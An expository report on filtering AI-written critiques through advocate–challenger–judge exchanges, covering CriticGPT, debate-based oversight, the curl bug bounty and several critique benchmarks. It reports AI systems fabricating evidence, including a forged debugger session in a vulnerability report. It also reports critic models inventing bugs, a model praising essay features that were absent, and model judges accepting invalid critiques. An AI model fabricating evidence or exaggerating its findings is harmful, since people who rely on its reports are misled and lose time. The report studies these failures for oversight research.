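# Filtering AI-generated critiques by adversarial exchange: which critiques survive, and whether survival is evidence of truth

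## Why do AI-generated critiques need filtering?

A critique is a specific claim that a piece of work contains a fault, such as a proof step that does not follow, a program that crashes on certain input, or a misreading of the data in a paper. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write dozens of critiques in minutes, and people use them to review code, look for security holes and check the answers of other models. Many of these critiques are wrong, and finding out which ones often takes longer than writing them. One proposed remedy is adversarial exchange, in which one model argues for a critique, another argues against it, and a judge decides whether to keep it.

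A critique is valid if the fault it describes exists. Take a short Python function that averages a list of whole numbers by dividing their sum by their count. A model's critique might be that the sum will grow too large for the computer to store, but Python sets no fixed limit on the size of whole numbers, so this fault does not exist. Another critique might be that a comment in the code misspells a word, which is true but hardly matters. Or suppose the function returns wrong averages because it skips the last number, and the critique attributes them to the division rounding down. This critique is invalid even though the function is faulty, and a programmer who trusts it will change the division, which works, without fixing the error.

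By this definition, the complaint about spelling is valid and the complaint about rounding is invalid. But a researcher who asks only whether the work is faulty will count the complaint about rounding as valid, and one who asks whether a critique is useful will reject the complaint about spelling. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different error rates for the same critiques.

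An adversarial exchange has three roles. The advocate argues that the critique is valid, the challenger argues that it is invalid, and the judge (a model, a person or a fixed rule) then decides whether to keep it. Suppose the critique is that the averaging function crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The challenger answers that the program calls the function in only one place, after checking that the list isn't empty. The advocate points to another call, in the code for a monthly report, that has no such check. The judge now has to read only a few lines instead of searching the whole program. A critique that the judge keeps has survived. A judge that trusts the advocate without checking the code may keep an invalid critique, which is called a false survivor. Some sources call the advocate the reviewer or the prosecutor, and the challenger the author or the defender.

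### Model-written critiques from 2022 to 2024

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters miss more faults as the answers get harder to check. Researchers at OpenAI first trained models to write critiques to help human raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They counted a critique as "helpful", their test of validity, if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. Paid labellers listed about 50% more faults in a summary when they were shown eight model-written critiques than when they were shown none. For model-written summaries, the share in which labellers found any fault rose from 54% to 78%.

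That rise alone proves little, since the labellers might simply have believed the model. Saunders and colleagues saw the problem and asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that its writer recorded. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged every other critique of their summaries, and accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without. So the model added valid critiques without making the mixture noticeably worse. More than a quarter of the critiques were still invalid in both groups, after a person had chosen or written every one of them. (The writers were judging criticism of their own work, so they may have been strict.)

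The model in Saunders and colleagues' study had to name a fault even when the summary was perfect. It also produced separate scores estimating whether a summary had any fault and whether a given critique was helpful, which the researchers used as an early filter. When the model revised its own summaries, revisions made with a critique appeared better than those made without one, but only when the critique was the one with the highest helpfulness score out of several. Saunders and colleagues call these results somewhat noisy.

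*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code and introduced CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In blind comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

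The model-written critiques also contained many more invented bugs and nitpicks than the human ones. The two findings are compatible because the contractors compared whole texts, each with several comments. McAleese and colleagues call the whole text a "critique", but each comment is also a critique in the narrower sense of one claimed fault. A contractor can reasonably prefer a text that reports one serious bug and one false alarm to a text that misses the bug. Training lowered the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks compared with ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate as quite high.

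They also found that the two kinds of error pull against each other. The chance of catching a particular bug rose with the number of claims a critic made, and models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. McAleese and colleagues compare this to precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the critic's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the known bugs in the code that the critic catches. To move between the two, they generated 28 candidate texts for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

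$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the text comments on, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the experimenters set. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer texts, which catch more and invent more. McAleese and colleagues could trace this curve but did not know which point on it would serve human raters best.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and deleted or edited the ones they distrusted, achieved a better tradeoff between catching real bugs and reporting invented ones than the model did alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model and let through fewer invented ones. Filtering is useful because the critic can report every possible bug it finds if a later stage is good at removing the false ones. In this experiment, however, paid programmers did the filtering, and contractors working without CriticGPT took a median of about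 fifty minutes to write a critique of a single example.

### What checking costs: curl and the Internet Bug Bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, that is, bugs that an attacker could exploit. Each report was a critique, and it passed if curl's security team confirmed a vulnerability.

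By July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that three or four of the team's seven members looked at each report, each spending half an hour to three hours on it. By these figures, the team reads twenty reports for every real vulnerability, which takes roughly 30 to 240 person-hours. At the rate of earlier years, a little over 15%, it would take roughly 10 to 80 person-hours.

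Some of the reports looked thoroughly documented. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included steps to reproduce it and output from a debugger. Stenberg said in a conference talk that the function it named did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). He admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

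In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the scheme would stop on 31 January 2026. It had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over 100,000 dollars. Besides the AI-generated junk, Stenberg complained of reporters who went to extreme lengths to argue for a finding and rarely helped to fix anything. In the terms used above, these many reporters were persistent advocates, and curl's security team had to be both challenger and judge.

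Then the reports got better. On 1 March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, the company that had previously hosted its reports, but without offering rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April junk was no longer a problem and the confirmed share was back at 15 or 16%, although reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that curl had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. Better tools may explain the improvement, but curl had also stopped offering rewards a month before its return, and we can't separate the two causes using curl's figures.

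If better tools explain the change in these figures, they raised both the number of claims and the share that were true, whereas a single critic like CriticGPT has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Recall can't be measured, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities curl still contains.

The errors have also changed in kind. In October 2026 Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but that AI tools were still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. A batch from the following month shows how large that difference can be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities, and in early November it sent curl 45 of them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the team's verdicts:

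| Verdict of the curl team | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| A real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding in the last row was backwards, and the patch it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described. The batch was 11% valid if only confirmed vulnerabilities count, and 91% valid if any real problem counts. curl had also just become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15 or 16% from the spring. Other suppliers report better results. For example, AISLE (2026), which sells AI-powered security scanning, states in a press release that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August.

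Better reports have not reduced the workload. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each issue takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. According to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day for part of October, and the team decided to handle all but the serious ones in public so that others could help.

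HackerOne's own decision in March 2026 concerns this second kind of burden. The company ran the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that paid for vulnerabilities found in widely used open-source software and had covered curl's rewards. HackerOne (2026) stopped taking new submissions on 27 March because, it said, AI-assisted research was turning up vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. It did not mention false reports. The pool's earlier rules had paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so the work of debunking false reports fell to the maintainers before a claim reached the pool. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, suspended its own rewards because the pool had financed them.

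The two cases call for different filters. In 2025, curl needed a filter to remove invalid critiques before people spent hours on them. The Internet Bug Bounty had too many valid ones, so a filter would have helped only by ranking them by importance.

### The origin of the exchange in AI safety via debate

The idea of having an opponent answer a doubtful critique is older than CriticGPT. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. The person may not see a flaw in an answer. A model could point it out, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, because it can have a flaw of its own, as can any criticism of it. The proposal was to let two models argue until they reach a statement that the person can assess.

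"AI safety via debate" describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason. After Bob's reply, the judge needs to know something about passport processing but very little about either destination.

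In the game, Alice's objection is a critique, and Bob challenges it. A filter for critiques repeats this exchange separately for every objection. CriticGPT stops after the objection, with no challenge to it. McAleese and colleagues list this as a limitation because a single step of critique may be much weaker than a debate.

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on one claim, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting. Their theoretical argument also assumed that the honest side had enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later weakened that assumption. In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of each handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from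 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents could pick misleading pixels but could not forge them, and Irving and colleagues state that debate works only if the material revealed to the judge cannot be a lie. The HTTP/3 report did not meet this condition because its debugger session was forged, and a judge who only read the report could not have detected the forgery.

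## How does an exchange decide which critiques survive?

In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge picks the better of two answers. A filter for critiques has a different task, because one review often mixes valid and invalid complaints and the judge has to separate them. The systems that researchers have built for this differ in detail, but the general procedure is as follows:

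1. Split the review into single critiques, each claiming one fault.
2. State each critique with its location in the work and the evidence for it, such as a quotation or a line of code.
3. Let the challenger answer, for instance by pointing to a passage that already deals with the problem.
4. Let the advocate reply, narrow the critique to whatever the answer leaves standing, or concede.
5. Stop when the advocate concedes, when neither side has anything new to add, or after a fixed number of rounds.
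6. Have the judge score the critique or give a verdict on it.
7. Keep the critique, revise it (by lowering its severity, for example) or reject it.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) follows this procedure closely. It describes a system that looks for limitations which the authors of a machine-learning paper did not mention. Five advocates work separately, each on one subject: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. An advocate states a critique with a quotation and the section it comes from. The challenger answers in the role of the paper's authors, and the advocate then revises the critique or concedes, which ends the exchange. The judge rules that the critique is valid, that the paper credibly deals with it, or that there is too little information to tell. Only critiques ruled valid go on. (The system's own names are confusing here, since it calls the advocate a "skeptic" and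 the challenger a "paper advocate".)

A final model call then reviews each surviving critique from the viewpoint of all five subjects. Of the 908 critiques that reached this stage, it endorsed 510, rejected two, and either merged the remaining 396 with others or changed their severity or category. *Tree-of-Concerns* takes the two rejections as confirming that the exchange had already removed the invalid critiques, but they could equally mean that the final check rarely rejects even invalid critiques. In a test on 100 papers, a model compared the system's final critiques with weaknesses raised by human reviewers or later papers, and found matches for about 40% of the critiques. The unmatched ones may still be valid, because those lists of weaknesses are incomplete.

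### An invented example

Suppose a paper presents a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a reviewing model writes a paragraph of complaints about it, including that the test set overlaps the training set. Such an overlap would be serious, because a program can do well on X-rays it has already seen without being able to diagnose new patients.

Step 1 separates this complaint from the others in the paragraph. In step 2 the advocate locates it in the section on data and quotes a sentence: "We divided the 10,000 images at random into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing." The challenger answers that the authors removed duplicate images beforehand, so no image is in both sets. The advocate accepts this and narrows the critique. The 10,000 images come from 4,000 patients, so dividing them at random would put images of the same patient in both sets, and the program might recognise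 patients instead of the disease.

The challenger replies that the paper also mentions following "the hospital's standard protocol", and that such protocols usually keep each patient's images together. The advocate points out that the paper never describes the protocol. Neither side can find anything else in the text, so the exchange stops. The judge puts the probability that the narrowed critique is right at 60%.

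The judge would have had reason to reject the critique as originally worded, since no image appears twice, but the exchange improved it. Anyone measuring how well such a filter works therefore has to check the version that survived, because the advocate's original may have been wrong. Whether 60% is enough to keep the critique depends on the burden of proof, discussed below.

### What each side argues and sees

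Which critiques survive depends first on whether the exchange judges them separately or together. A judge who ruled on the whole review of the X-ray paper would have to accept or reject the complaint about overlap together with all the others. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the challenger answer each weakness separately. This requires more model calls and can also miss a serious problem, because two small faults may add up to one that neither critique mentions.

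Designers also have to decide whether the challenger must attack the critique or may agree with it. *Tree-of-Concerns* instructs the challenger to admit a limitation if the paper under review doesn't address it. The challenger at least partly agrees with the critique in all three transcripts in the main text. In one of them, the critique's advocate also concedes, because its complaint was only that a paper on sound synthesis lacks theorems, which the paper never claimed to have.

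If the challenger is allowed to agree with a critique, its agreement is evidence for the critique only if it would have objected to an invalid one. Models often accept invalid critiques. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge, without any exchange, whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students was valid. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback, counting it as valid unless it was incorrect or referred to code that did not exist. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

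Requiring the challenger to attack counteracts this readiness to agree, but the judge then learns nothing from the mere fact that the challenger objects, and has to assess the content of the objection. In the X-ray example, a challenger required to attack would have raised the hospital's protocol whether or not it found the point convincing.

The two sides can take turns, as in the example, or write at the same time. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a method for finding software defects, they write at the same time, and the first challengers see only the claim, so that the advocate's reasoning cannot influence them. However, the advocate cannot narrow a critique in response to an answer it has not seen. Taking turns lets the advocate do so, but gives one side the last word.

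The order in which a model judge sees two responses can change its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges that chose between two responses. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the stronger MiniMax-M2.7. If both sides write simultaneously, a filter can show the judge their statements in both orders and treat the verdict as uncertain if it changes. With alternating turns, each reply depends on the one before, so testing the other order requires running the exchange again.

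The case for hiding the advocate's reasoning from the challenger rests partly on research about reviewers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed that a model should review work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, and Agarwal cites its favourable result. Song, its author, later weakened that result in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reanalysed the reviews of 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors, after excluding one run that might not have been unedited model output. The fresh-session reviewer scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the same-session reviewer scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) also treats the matter as unresolved. However, these reviewers were looking for errors in a work, and a challenger who has to answer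 a specific claim may be easier or harder to mislead.

Which critiques survive can also depend on whether the judge sees the original work. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, the judge's prompt contains both sides' statements and quotations, but not the paper. Only 320 of the 519 quotations in the system's final output appear word for word in the papers. *Tree-of-Concerns* attributes the rest to advocates that combined several passages into a paraphrase. That may be true, but a judge who has only the quotations cannot tell a paraphrase from an invention. The forged debugger session in the curl report posed the same problem, although here a simple text search would find the quotations that need checking.

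Giving the judge the whole work solves this problem, but the judge may then evaluate the work directly and give the exchange little weight. If the work is a long program or a difficult proof, the judge may also be unable to assess it at all, which is the situation debate was meant for.

### Votes, vetoes and the burden of proof

With a single judge, the filter can use the judge's verdict directly or compare a score with a threshold. Zou and colleagues, for example, discard a weakness if its combined score for validity and evidence is still below 0.4 after three rounds. With several judges or challengers, the filter also needs a rule for combining their decisions. A majority vote rejects a critique only if most of them object. A veto lets a minority reject it, and in Agarwal's method a single refutation grounded in the code is enough. Vetoes remove more invalid critiques, but one mistaken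 challenger can also remove a valid one.

Jain and colleagues compared these rules on the students' programs. Requiring a majority of the 14 judges to reject an item removed 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges reject an item raised this to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. Even so, more than two thirds of the invalid feedback survived. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to find that four was the best number, so choosing the number for a new task would need some labelled examples.

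Every such rule sets a burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the judge is unsure. In the X-ray example, the judge could follow the rule "reject the critique unless the advocate has shown that patients appear in both sets". The judge would then reject the critique, because the advocate has shown only that this is likely. With the same paper, the same arguments and the same opinion of them, the judge would keep the critique under the rule "keep the critique unless the challenger has shown that the sets are separate", because the challenger has only guessed at what the protocol says.

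The choice can be made more exact if we put a cost on each kind of error. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that the critique is valid, $F$ the cost of a false survivor and $M$ the cost of a false rejection. Keeping the critique has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pM$. It is therefore better to keep the critique when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose every surviving critique forces researchers to repeat weeks of experiments, so that keeping a false critique is four times as bad as rejecting a true one. The threshold is then 0.8, and a judge with $p = 0.6$ rejects the critique. If a hospital is about to use the program on patients, rejecting a true critique may instead be four times as bad as keeping a false one. The threshold then drops to 0.2, and the same judge keeps the critique. This calculation is reliable only if $p$ is accurate, and a judge that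 agrees too readily will give too high a $p$.

The burden of proof matters less if someone can obtain a witness, which is evidence that can be checked directly. If the lists of patients in each set were public, the advocate could name a patient who appears in both. The judge would look up that patient, and $p$ would move close to 0 or 1.

*Tree-of-Concerns* puts the burden of proof on the advocate, since the judge drops any critique it finds unclear. In other systems, the burden is a side effect of the software. About 9.7% of the labels in Jain and colleagues' study were missing, mostly because models did not format their output as required. If all 14 judges vote, rejecting feedback when at least four call it invalid is nearly the same as keeping it when at least ten call it valid. When votes are missing, the second rule counts them against the feedback, and it performed worse because most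 of the feedback was valid. The majority rule had the same weakness, and its largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 14.8% to 4.8% once the researchers recovered most of the missing labels.

A tie-breaking rule has the most influence on close votes, which are also where panels are least reliable. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examined panels of models that voted on whether code was correct. The panels wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct code when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close. The share of incorrect code they wrongly accepted rose less steeply, from 39.1% to 53.6%. If the critique is "this code is wrong", a false critique survives when the panel rejects correct code. A filter that resolves close votes in favour of the critique would therefore add to the error that rises more steeply when votes are close.

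### CourtEval and an essay scorer

Some systems use courtroom roles without filtering critiques. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) uses them to grade texts such as summaries and chatbot replies. A grader gives the text a score, usually with reasons. A critic is then instructed to challenge the score "as thoroughly as possible", and a defender disputes the critic's arguments. The grader reads both and revises the score, and the process can repeat. A fourth model passes messages between them.

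In this report's terms, CourtEval has only one critique, "this score is wrong". The critic is its advocate, the defender is the challenger, and the grader is the judge, reviewing its own earlier score. CourtEval outputs a new score, not a list of surviving critiques. The paper describes the defender's turn inconsistently. In the written steps, the defender answers the critic's arguments, but in the published algorithm it receives only the score and the task.

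Kumar and colleagues tested CourtEval on two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval has 1,600 summaries of news articles, and Topical-Chat has 360 replies from conversations. The measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the texts in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The comparison included G-Eval, in which a single model gives the score, and DEBATE, in which a critic attacks the score and nobody defends it. These are the average correlations when every method used the model GPT-4o:

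| Method | Roles | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | Grader only | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| DEBATE | Grader and critic | 0.592 | 0.685 |
| CourtEval | Grader, critic and defender | 0.621 | 0.736 |

CourtEval also had the highest average with three other models. But Kumar and colleagues did not test the system without the critic or the defender to see what each contributes. The closest available evidence is the comparison with DEBATE, which suggests that a critic accounts for more of the gain than a defender does. The two systems also differ in their prompts and procedure, so we can't attribute the remaining 0.03 to 0.05 to the defender. Four rounds take about twelve times as long as a single grader.

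In one of the published examples, the grader gives a summary of a football story 3 out of 5 for coherence, and the critic argues for a 1. The defender calls this too harsh and proposes a 2, the score people gave, and the grader adopts it. The defender was supposed to support the original 3, so it matched the human score only by partly abandoning its role. When judging fluency, the system still typically erred by penalizing minor punctuation errors, informal phrases and abrupt transitions more severely than people did, even though the defender was there to prevent harsh scores.

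*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that uses such roles to score school essays on one quality at a time, such as organisation. One model argues only for the essay's strengths. A second model reads this argument and replies only with weaknesses. Both must cite evidence from the essay, and neither may suggest a score. A third model reads the essay and the exchange and chooses the score.

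Keramati and colleagues also reverse the names used here. Their Advocate speaks for the essay and is therefore the challenger, while their Skeptic is the advocate of the critiques. Unusually, the challenger speaks before anyone has made a critique. Nobody answers the critiques afterwards, so steps 3 and 4 of the general procedure are missing.

Keramati and colleagues had another model rate how well the two sides did their jobs, but not whether their conclusions were right. The side defending the essay mostly failed by exaggerating. It presented weak passages as strong and sometimes praised features the essay did not have. The critical side more often broke its instructions. The dataset replaces names and numbers with codes to protect the students' privacy, and the critical side kept criticising these codes even though the models had been told to ignore them. A model that must find weaknesses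 will apparently report an artefact of the dataset as the student's mistake, and in this design no challenger can point out the error.

The study shows how one-sided instructions can go wrong. It does not report whether the final scores agreed with human raters' scores, so it gives no evidence that the exchange improved the grading.

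## How can one tell whether survival tracks truth?

Doctors judge a medical test by how often it is positive in people with the disease and in people without it. An adversarial exchange can be judged the same way, by the chance $a$ that a valid critique survives and the chance $b$ that an invalid one does. The share of surviving critiques that are valid also depends on the base rate $p$, the share of candidate critiques that are valid before filtering.

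Of $N$ candidates, $Np$ are valid, and $Npa$ of those survive. The remaining $N(1-p)$ are invalid, and $N(1-p)b$ of those survive. Dividing the valid survivors by all survivors gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

while recall is simply $a$. Survival is evidence of validity only if a survivor is more likely to be valid than a candidate picked at random, which means that precision has to be higher than $p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ leaves $a$ over $pa + (1-p)b$. This denominator is the survival rate of all candidates together, so it lies between $a$ and $b$, and the ratio is above 1 exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$.

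If 30 of 100 candidate critiques are valid, a filter with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ keeps 24 of the 30 valid critiques and 14 of the 70 invalid ones, so its precision is 24 out of 38, or 63%. If only 5 of the 100 are valid, the same filter keeps 4 valid critiques and 19 invalid ones, and its precision drops to 17%. Its rejection rate rises from 62% to 77% because more of the candidates are invalid.

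A filter can also reject 79% of its candidates at random. Then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.21, and the survivors are valid as often as the candidates were. A rejection rate alone is therefore no evidence of whether the surviving critiques are true.

When valid critiques are rare, lowering $b$ helps more than raising $a$. The filter multiplies the odds that a critique is valid by $a/b$, which is 4 in the example. A second pass would multiply them by 4 again only if its errors were independent of the first's. Some studies instead report $a - b$ (Youden's J), which is 0.6 both in the example and for a filter with $a = 0.61$ and $b = 0.01$. But with 5 valid candidates in 100, the latter filter keeps about three valid critiques and one invalid one, a precision of 76%, compared with 17% for the filter in the example.

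Estimating these rates requires checking a sample of the rejected critiques as well as the survivors. Suppose someone checks the 38 survivors above and finds 24 valid. If the 62 rejected critiques contain 6 valid ones, the filter works well. If they contain 39, then 63 of the 100 candidates were valid before filtering, and the filter did no better than chance. If the exchange rewrites critiques, one also has to check the originals, since repairs can raise precision even when the filter selects no better than chance.

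### Measured rates and borrowed base rates

A few recent benchmarks label the critiques themselves, which makes it possible to measure $a$ and $b$. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CRJudgeBench*, collected 1,199 comments on proposed changes to Python projects. A comment counted as valid if its technical claims were correct and applied to the code it referred to. Models then judged 359 of these comments, 63.8% of them valid, with access to the project's code but without an exchange:

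| Judge | Valid comments kept ($a$) | Invalid comments kept ($b$) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 98.7% | 62.3% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 88.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 90.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 87.8% | 97.7% | 61.3% |

For the Qwen model, $a$ is smaller than $b$, so its approval was slight evidence against a comment. Sentinel is the same model after Pan and colleagues trained it on other comments from the benchmark, so some of its gain may come from learning what the benchmark's invalid comments look like. The true values of $b$ are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because when a model corrected the error in a comment and then approved the corrected version, Pan and colleagues counted this as a rejection.

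The base rate in this test is artificial because Pan and colleagues added 370 invalid comments, made by altering valid ones, to the 764 valid and 65 invalid comments that people had written. Without the altered comments, filtering with GLM-5.3 would raise the share of valid comments from 92% to about 94%. If it filtered AI-generated critiques of which 5% were valid, it would raise that share to about 6%. Both figures hold only if $a$ and $b$ stay the same, but $a$ and $b$ probably depend on who wrote the critiques and how subtle the errors are.

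Conversely, a benchmark can make critiques look more reliable than they would be in use. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 program changes, or patches, at three effort settings. The critique here is "this patch is wrong", and 55 of the patches were wrong by the study's labels. Over all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, so 88% of their rejections were right. But Shen and colleagues estimate that only about 17% of the patches that pass the benchmark's usual tests are wrong. At that rate, about half of the rejections would be right.

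The base rate also depends on the instructions given to the model that writes the critiques. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a review agent is told to find every hidden problem, its useful comments can be few compared with its spurious ones. Two filters can therefore be compared only if they receive the same candidate critiques.

### Stand-ins for truth

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which critiques are valid. In practice, researchers use a stand-in:

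| Stand-in | A critique counts as valid if |
|---|---|
| Execution | running the program shows the fault, for example through a failing test |
| Planted errors | it describes an error that the researchers inserted |
| Expert labels | a specialist judges it correct |
| Agreement with human reviews | a human reviewer made the same criticism |
| Acceptance | the author or maintainer agrees with it or acts on it |
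| Known answers | it calls an answer wrong that differs from the recorded one |

Running code settles a dispute only if the tests check the right behaviour. The patches in Shen and colleagues' study came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. Those tests are too weak, and a stricter set called SWE-ABS rejects 18.6% of the patches that pass them. But the stricter tests are derived from the official fix, and some check for details that aren't in the problem report, such as the name of a helper function. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 patch labels and changed 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. Even then, 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong may have failed tests of behaviour that the report doesn't require. Without those 32, the finding that more effort lets fewer wrong patches through no longer held for any model.

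They rechecked every label because rechecking only those the reviewer disagreed with would have favoured the reviewer. Likewise, if researchers recheck only the surviving critiques labelled invalid, the exchange's measured precision can rise but not fall.

Tests that a model writes can be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes 16 model-written checking programs that rejected permitted solutions, in some cases because the checker did not accept a format that the task allowed. No test exists for many critiques, such as the complaint that a paper ignores an alternative explanation.

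**Planted errors** tell researchers exactly what is wrong and where, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models accept false statements about clinical trials, tables and charts. Researchers usually make such statements by changing one conspicuous element, such as a number. Liu and colleagues also made statements whose conspicuous part was true but whose error lay in how several pieces of evidence fit together. All eight commercial models rejected fewer of these. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of the ordinary false statements about charts and 61% of the harder ones. A value of $b$ measured on simple planted errors can therefore be too low. Estimates from CRJudgeBench may have this problem, because Pan and colleagues made its invalid comments by reversing a word, changing the name of a code element or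 attaching the comment to the wrong place.

Instructing Gemini to check every part of a statement made it accept fewer false statements, but also fewer true ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the model's threshold for accepting statements, not its ability to reason about the evidence. A study that planted only invalid critiques would have measured the fall in $b$ but not the fall in $a$.

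With planted errors, it is also unclear how to score a critique that describes a different fault, which may be just as real. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with known defects from real projects, so it reports both the share of known defects that an agent finds, about a third for the best systems, and the share of comments that someone could usefully act on. The first figure differs from a filter's recall because it also counts defects that no critique mentioned, which no filter can recover.

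**Expert labels** can be used for critiques that no program can check. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as correct only if its main point was right and clearly stated, so a true but unclear one could be marked incorrect. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. But most criticisms were rated correct, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28.

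Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such imbalance and came to 0.82. But a filter is meant to remove invalid critiques, and those are the ones the experts disagreed about. The agreement rate and the kappa together imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. If a filter keeps a critique that a single expert labelled invalid, the label may well be wrong.

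Narrower definitions make labelling easier but leave out some kinds of error. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, ReviewFact, from existing expert judgements of 9,267 review comments, including those in Kim and colleagues' study. ReviewFact counts a comment as wrong only if it states or presupposes something that the reviewed paper does not support. This excludes errors of judgement, such as an unreasonable demand for more experiments. By this definition, 2.5% of the comments on natural-science papers are wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues' scientists rejected between 8% and 21% of the criticisms, depending on the reviewer.

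Even this narrower task is hard. Given a random pair of one wrong and one correct comment, GPT-5.5 scored the wrong one lower 63 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionable labels account for part of the error. Song and colleagues examined a sample of comments from language-processing reviews that experts had labeled wrong and their own system had missed, and found the label questionable in 40% of them.

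**Agreement with human reviews** is easy to measure because the reviews already exist. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) treats engineers' comments on code as the truth, and *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) scores the correctness of AI comments on papers by their agreement with human opinions. Human reviewers are often right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) confirmed only 25 false comments among 1,987. But human reviewers also overlook a great deal. In Kim and colleagues' data, one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms that another raised about the same paper.

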